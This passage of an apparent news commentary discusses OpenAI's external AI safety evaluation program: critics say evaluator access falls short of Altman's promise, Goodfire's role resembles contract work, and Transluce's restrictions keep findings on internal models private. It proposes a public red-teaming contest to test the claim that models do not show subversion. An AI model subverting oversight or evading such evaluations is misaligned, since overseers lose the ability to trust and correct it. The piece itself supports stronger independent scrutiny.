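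Critics of the program mostly want it to go further. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

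Mowshowitz is glad that the program exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but agrees that it falls short of the promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a company needs people who help it fix problems, but such work shouldn't count as independent criticism.

Transluce's restriction on internal models is the most troubling of the published terms. If its staff found a serious problem in an unreleased model, they could tell only OpenAI and the committee. That might be enough to get the problem fixed, but other researchers would learn nothing from it, and the people who found it would get no public credit.

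OpenAI could make up for part of this by opening some of the same questions to everyone. A public contest on a released model, with a written definition of subversion and a neutral judge, could test the claim that strong red teaming doesn't elicit subversion. Checking the claim about internal use requires critics who can read the records and are free to say what they found.
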